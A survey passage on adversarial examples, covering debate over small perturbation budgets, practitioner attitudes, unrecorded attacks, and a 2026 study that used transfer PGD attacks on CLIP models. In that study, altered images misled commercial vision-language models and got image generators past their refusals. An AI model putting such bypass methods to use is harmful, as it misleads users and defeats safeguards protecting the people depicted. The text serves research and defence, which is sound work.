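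Gilmer and colleagues add that a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind blows some of them over. Its designers would gain little from a classifier that resists tiny changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs, as adversarially trained classifiers usually do. In 2018 they knew of no applied work that had both used the standard rules to secure a real system and analysed who might attack it.

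People with access to working systems have reached similar conclusions. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes a security review of machine-learning systems with millions of users. The reviewers could inspect everything and often found the weakness in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. For instance, if one model fails to reject an invalid input, the next model has to process something its designers never planned for. Making each model more accurate would not fix this.

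They judged simple attacks more likely than small pixel changes and just as hard to stop. They also noticed that physical adversarial examples worked in some video frames and failed in others, which fits the difficulty of hiding a sign from a car throughout its approach. Their evidence is hard to assess because they do not name the systems or count the flaws.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues summed up this criticism in the title of a 2022 paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about programs that detect network intruders, and adds that outsiders normally cannot see such a program's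 gradients or query it.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker without gradients could still use a similar method to its own gradient-based attack, by trying random changes and keeping the best. The Square attack in AutoAttack already does this with images, but it can need thousands of queries, so a system that blocks users after a few suspicious inputs would stop it. Evtimov and colleagues recommend such a limit because, in their review, attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew the whole system.

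### The reply that small changes come first

Researchers who defend small budgets mostly accept that the rules are unrealistic. Ian Goodfellow, who helped invent the fast gradient sign method, co-wrote both Gilmer and colleagues' critique and the 2019 guidance by Carlini and colleagues. That guidance defends small budgets as a well-defined problem that researchers can study carefully. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) leaves out larger changes, arguing that progress has been limited even in the simple setting of small ones. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes "necessary but not sufficient".

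Robustness to small pixel changes is necessary against an attacker who can edit the image file, because that attacker can make small changes as well as large ones. But someone beside a road cannot precisely change single pixel values, so a car may withstand most roadside attackers even if its model would fail a PGD test.

Resistance to small changes is not sufficient for security, which is the more serious problem for defence research. A model could resist every change within 8/255 and still miss a cropped video or a sign covered in stickers. Tests with small budgets are useful for finding out whether a training method works at all, but a high score is weak evidence that a product is secure unless its attackers work with image files and need their changes to go unnoticed.

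### Chatbots that look at pictures

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, face attackers of this kind. People send them image files, so an attacker can set every pixel value. The attacker also has a clear reason to keep the change small when another person will see the same picture and trust the model's answer. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, studied this threat on models in commercial use in early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2.

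They used transfer attacks. They ran PGD on several public CLIP models to move an image's embedding towards that of another image or a phrase, usually within a budget of 8/255, then gave the altered image to the commercial models. They avoided inventing a new attack so that the results would show the least an attacker could achieve.

| Test | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Eight photographs of well-known historical events, six models | The models called the events fake in 37.5% to 100% of answers |
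| 90 altered portraits of public figures, four models | The models failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases and named the attacker's choice in 22% to 54% |
| 100 altered portraits, with a request for a new picture that one image generator refuses to make of public figures | The generator accepted 86%, compared with none for the unaltered portraits |
| 100 altered explicit images, three image generators | The generators accepted 70% to 100% of requests, after refusing all the originals |

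Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate in the first test. The second test excluded it and GPT-5.4 because both normally decline to identify people in pictures, but these refusals did not fully protect them. In another test, the researchers altered a screenshot of a news article so that its embedding resembled the embedding of a picture of Elon Musk. Although the article's title named somebody else, every model except Llama 4 Maverick identified Musk on every attempt.

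Individual cases show other ways models might fail. By altering a picture of an acne drug to resemble a prenatal supplement, attackers got five of six models to describe the drug as safe to take during pregnancy, although it causes birth defects. Altering a cheap watch's picture also made every model tested switch its recommendation from a better watch to the cheap one.

These attacks usually worked less well on pictures with prominent writing, which the models can read. The picture of the drug needed changes of up to 32/255, which are easier to see, and some changes were visible even at 8/255. A long answer may also reveal the attack by describing an object that isn't in the picture. The historical test used only eight photographs, and the researchers chose many of the images by hand, but an attacker can also choose images carefully and try them out in private first.

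Such rehearsals weaken any partial defence. Zhang and colleagues consider a defence that stops 95% of attempts. If the outcomes were independent, an attacker with 20 versions of a picture would still have a 64% chance that at least one works. A limit on wrong inputs would not help much if the attacker spread the trials over several accounts.

Zhang and colleagues expect models to remain vulnerable in the near future, so they mostly suggest changes to the systems around the models. A platform could make the model describe what it sees, restrict how widely its answers spread, or use cameras that attach a cryptographic proof of origin to each photograph. The researchers reported their findings to xAI, which runs Grok, in February 2026 and received no response.

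Attack research was useful here because it revealed a harm that benchmark scores did not show. The researchers used an old method but recognised a setting where it could do damage. Their work therefore supports testing new uses of vision models more than it supports inventing new algorithms.

### What practitioners report

Many companies have known about adversarial examples for years but done little about them. *Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022) cites a small industry survey in which most organisations had heard of the problem but lacked tools to study or reduce it. One response was "This looks futuristic". Ahmed and colleagues blame part of this indifference on the white-box threat model, which assumes the attacker has access to the model's weights. Companies worry mainly about outsiders, and ordinary computer security can keep outsiders away from the weights while also protecting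 the rest of the system.

They also report that practitioners are unwilling to give up accuracy for robustness. In their own CIFAR-10 experiments, switching from ordinary to adversarial training lowered one network design's clean accuracy from 93.1% to 82.6%, and raised its accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack at 8/255 from 2.3% to 51.6%.

If all mistakes are equally harmful, the adversarially trained network is the better choice only when attackers have altered more than about 17% of the images it receives. The threshold is about 7% for the 2024 network with 73.7% robust accuracy, compared with the best ordinary network and assuming that attacks always fool the ordinary one. Few operators are likely to expect that many attacks. Adversarial training makes more sense where a mistake caused by an attacker does far more harm than an ordinary one. If it does 100 times as much harm, the 7% threshold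 falls below 0.1%.

Robust accuracy also doesn't measure how long a defence delays an attacker, which matters to a company that can detect and block suspicious users. The Ares program measures this delay by having a simulated attacker and defender take turns. In its first experiments, the defender switched at random between several models, and the attacker could see their gradients. The attacker generally won eventually, and adversarial training delayed the win only slightly.

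### Attacks that nobody records

The real-world attacks that Gilmer and colleagues document, such as cropped video streams and image spam, involve large, obvious changes. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described attacks like their own as something that might appear in the wild. This could mean that attackers have easier methods, as critics of small perturbation budgets would predict. But people are also most likely to notice and report obvious changes.

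When an attack succeeds with a tiny change to a picture, the picture still looks normal and the wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake. If a filter checks ten million pictures a day and gets 1% of them wrong, it makes 100,000 mistakes. A thousand successful attacks that day would raise the error rate to about 1.01%, and nobody would notice the difference without examining the pictures. The organisations in the survey that had no tools for studying such attacks could hardly have known whether they had suffered any.

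Companies may also keep quiet about weaknesses they know of. Wang and colleagues agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which car their attacks fooled, so its owners cannot learn about the flaw from the study.

Attacks can go unnoticed, so a lack of recorded incidents is poor evidence that they are rare, though it is no evidence that they are common. Deliberate tests on commercial products avoid this problem because the testers know which signs or pictures they have altered. Testers can measure how often an attack would work this way, but not how often anyone tries one.
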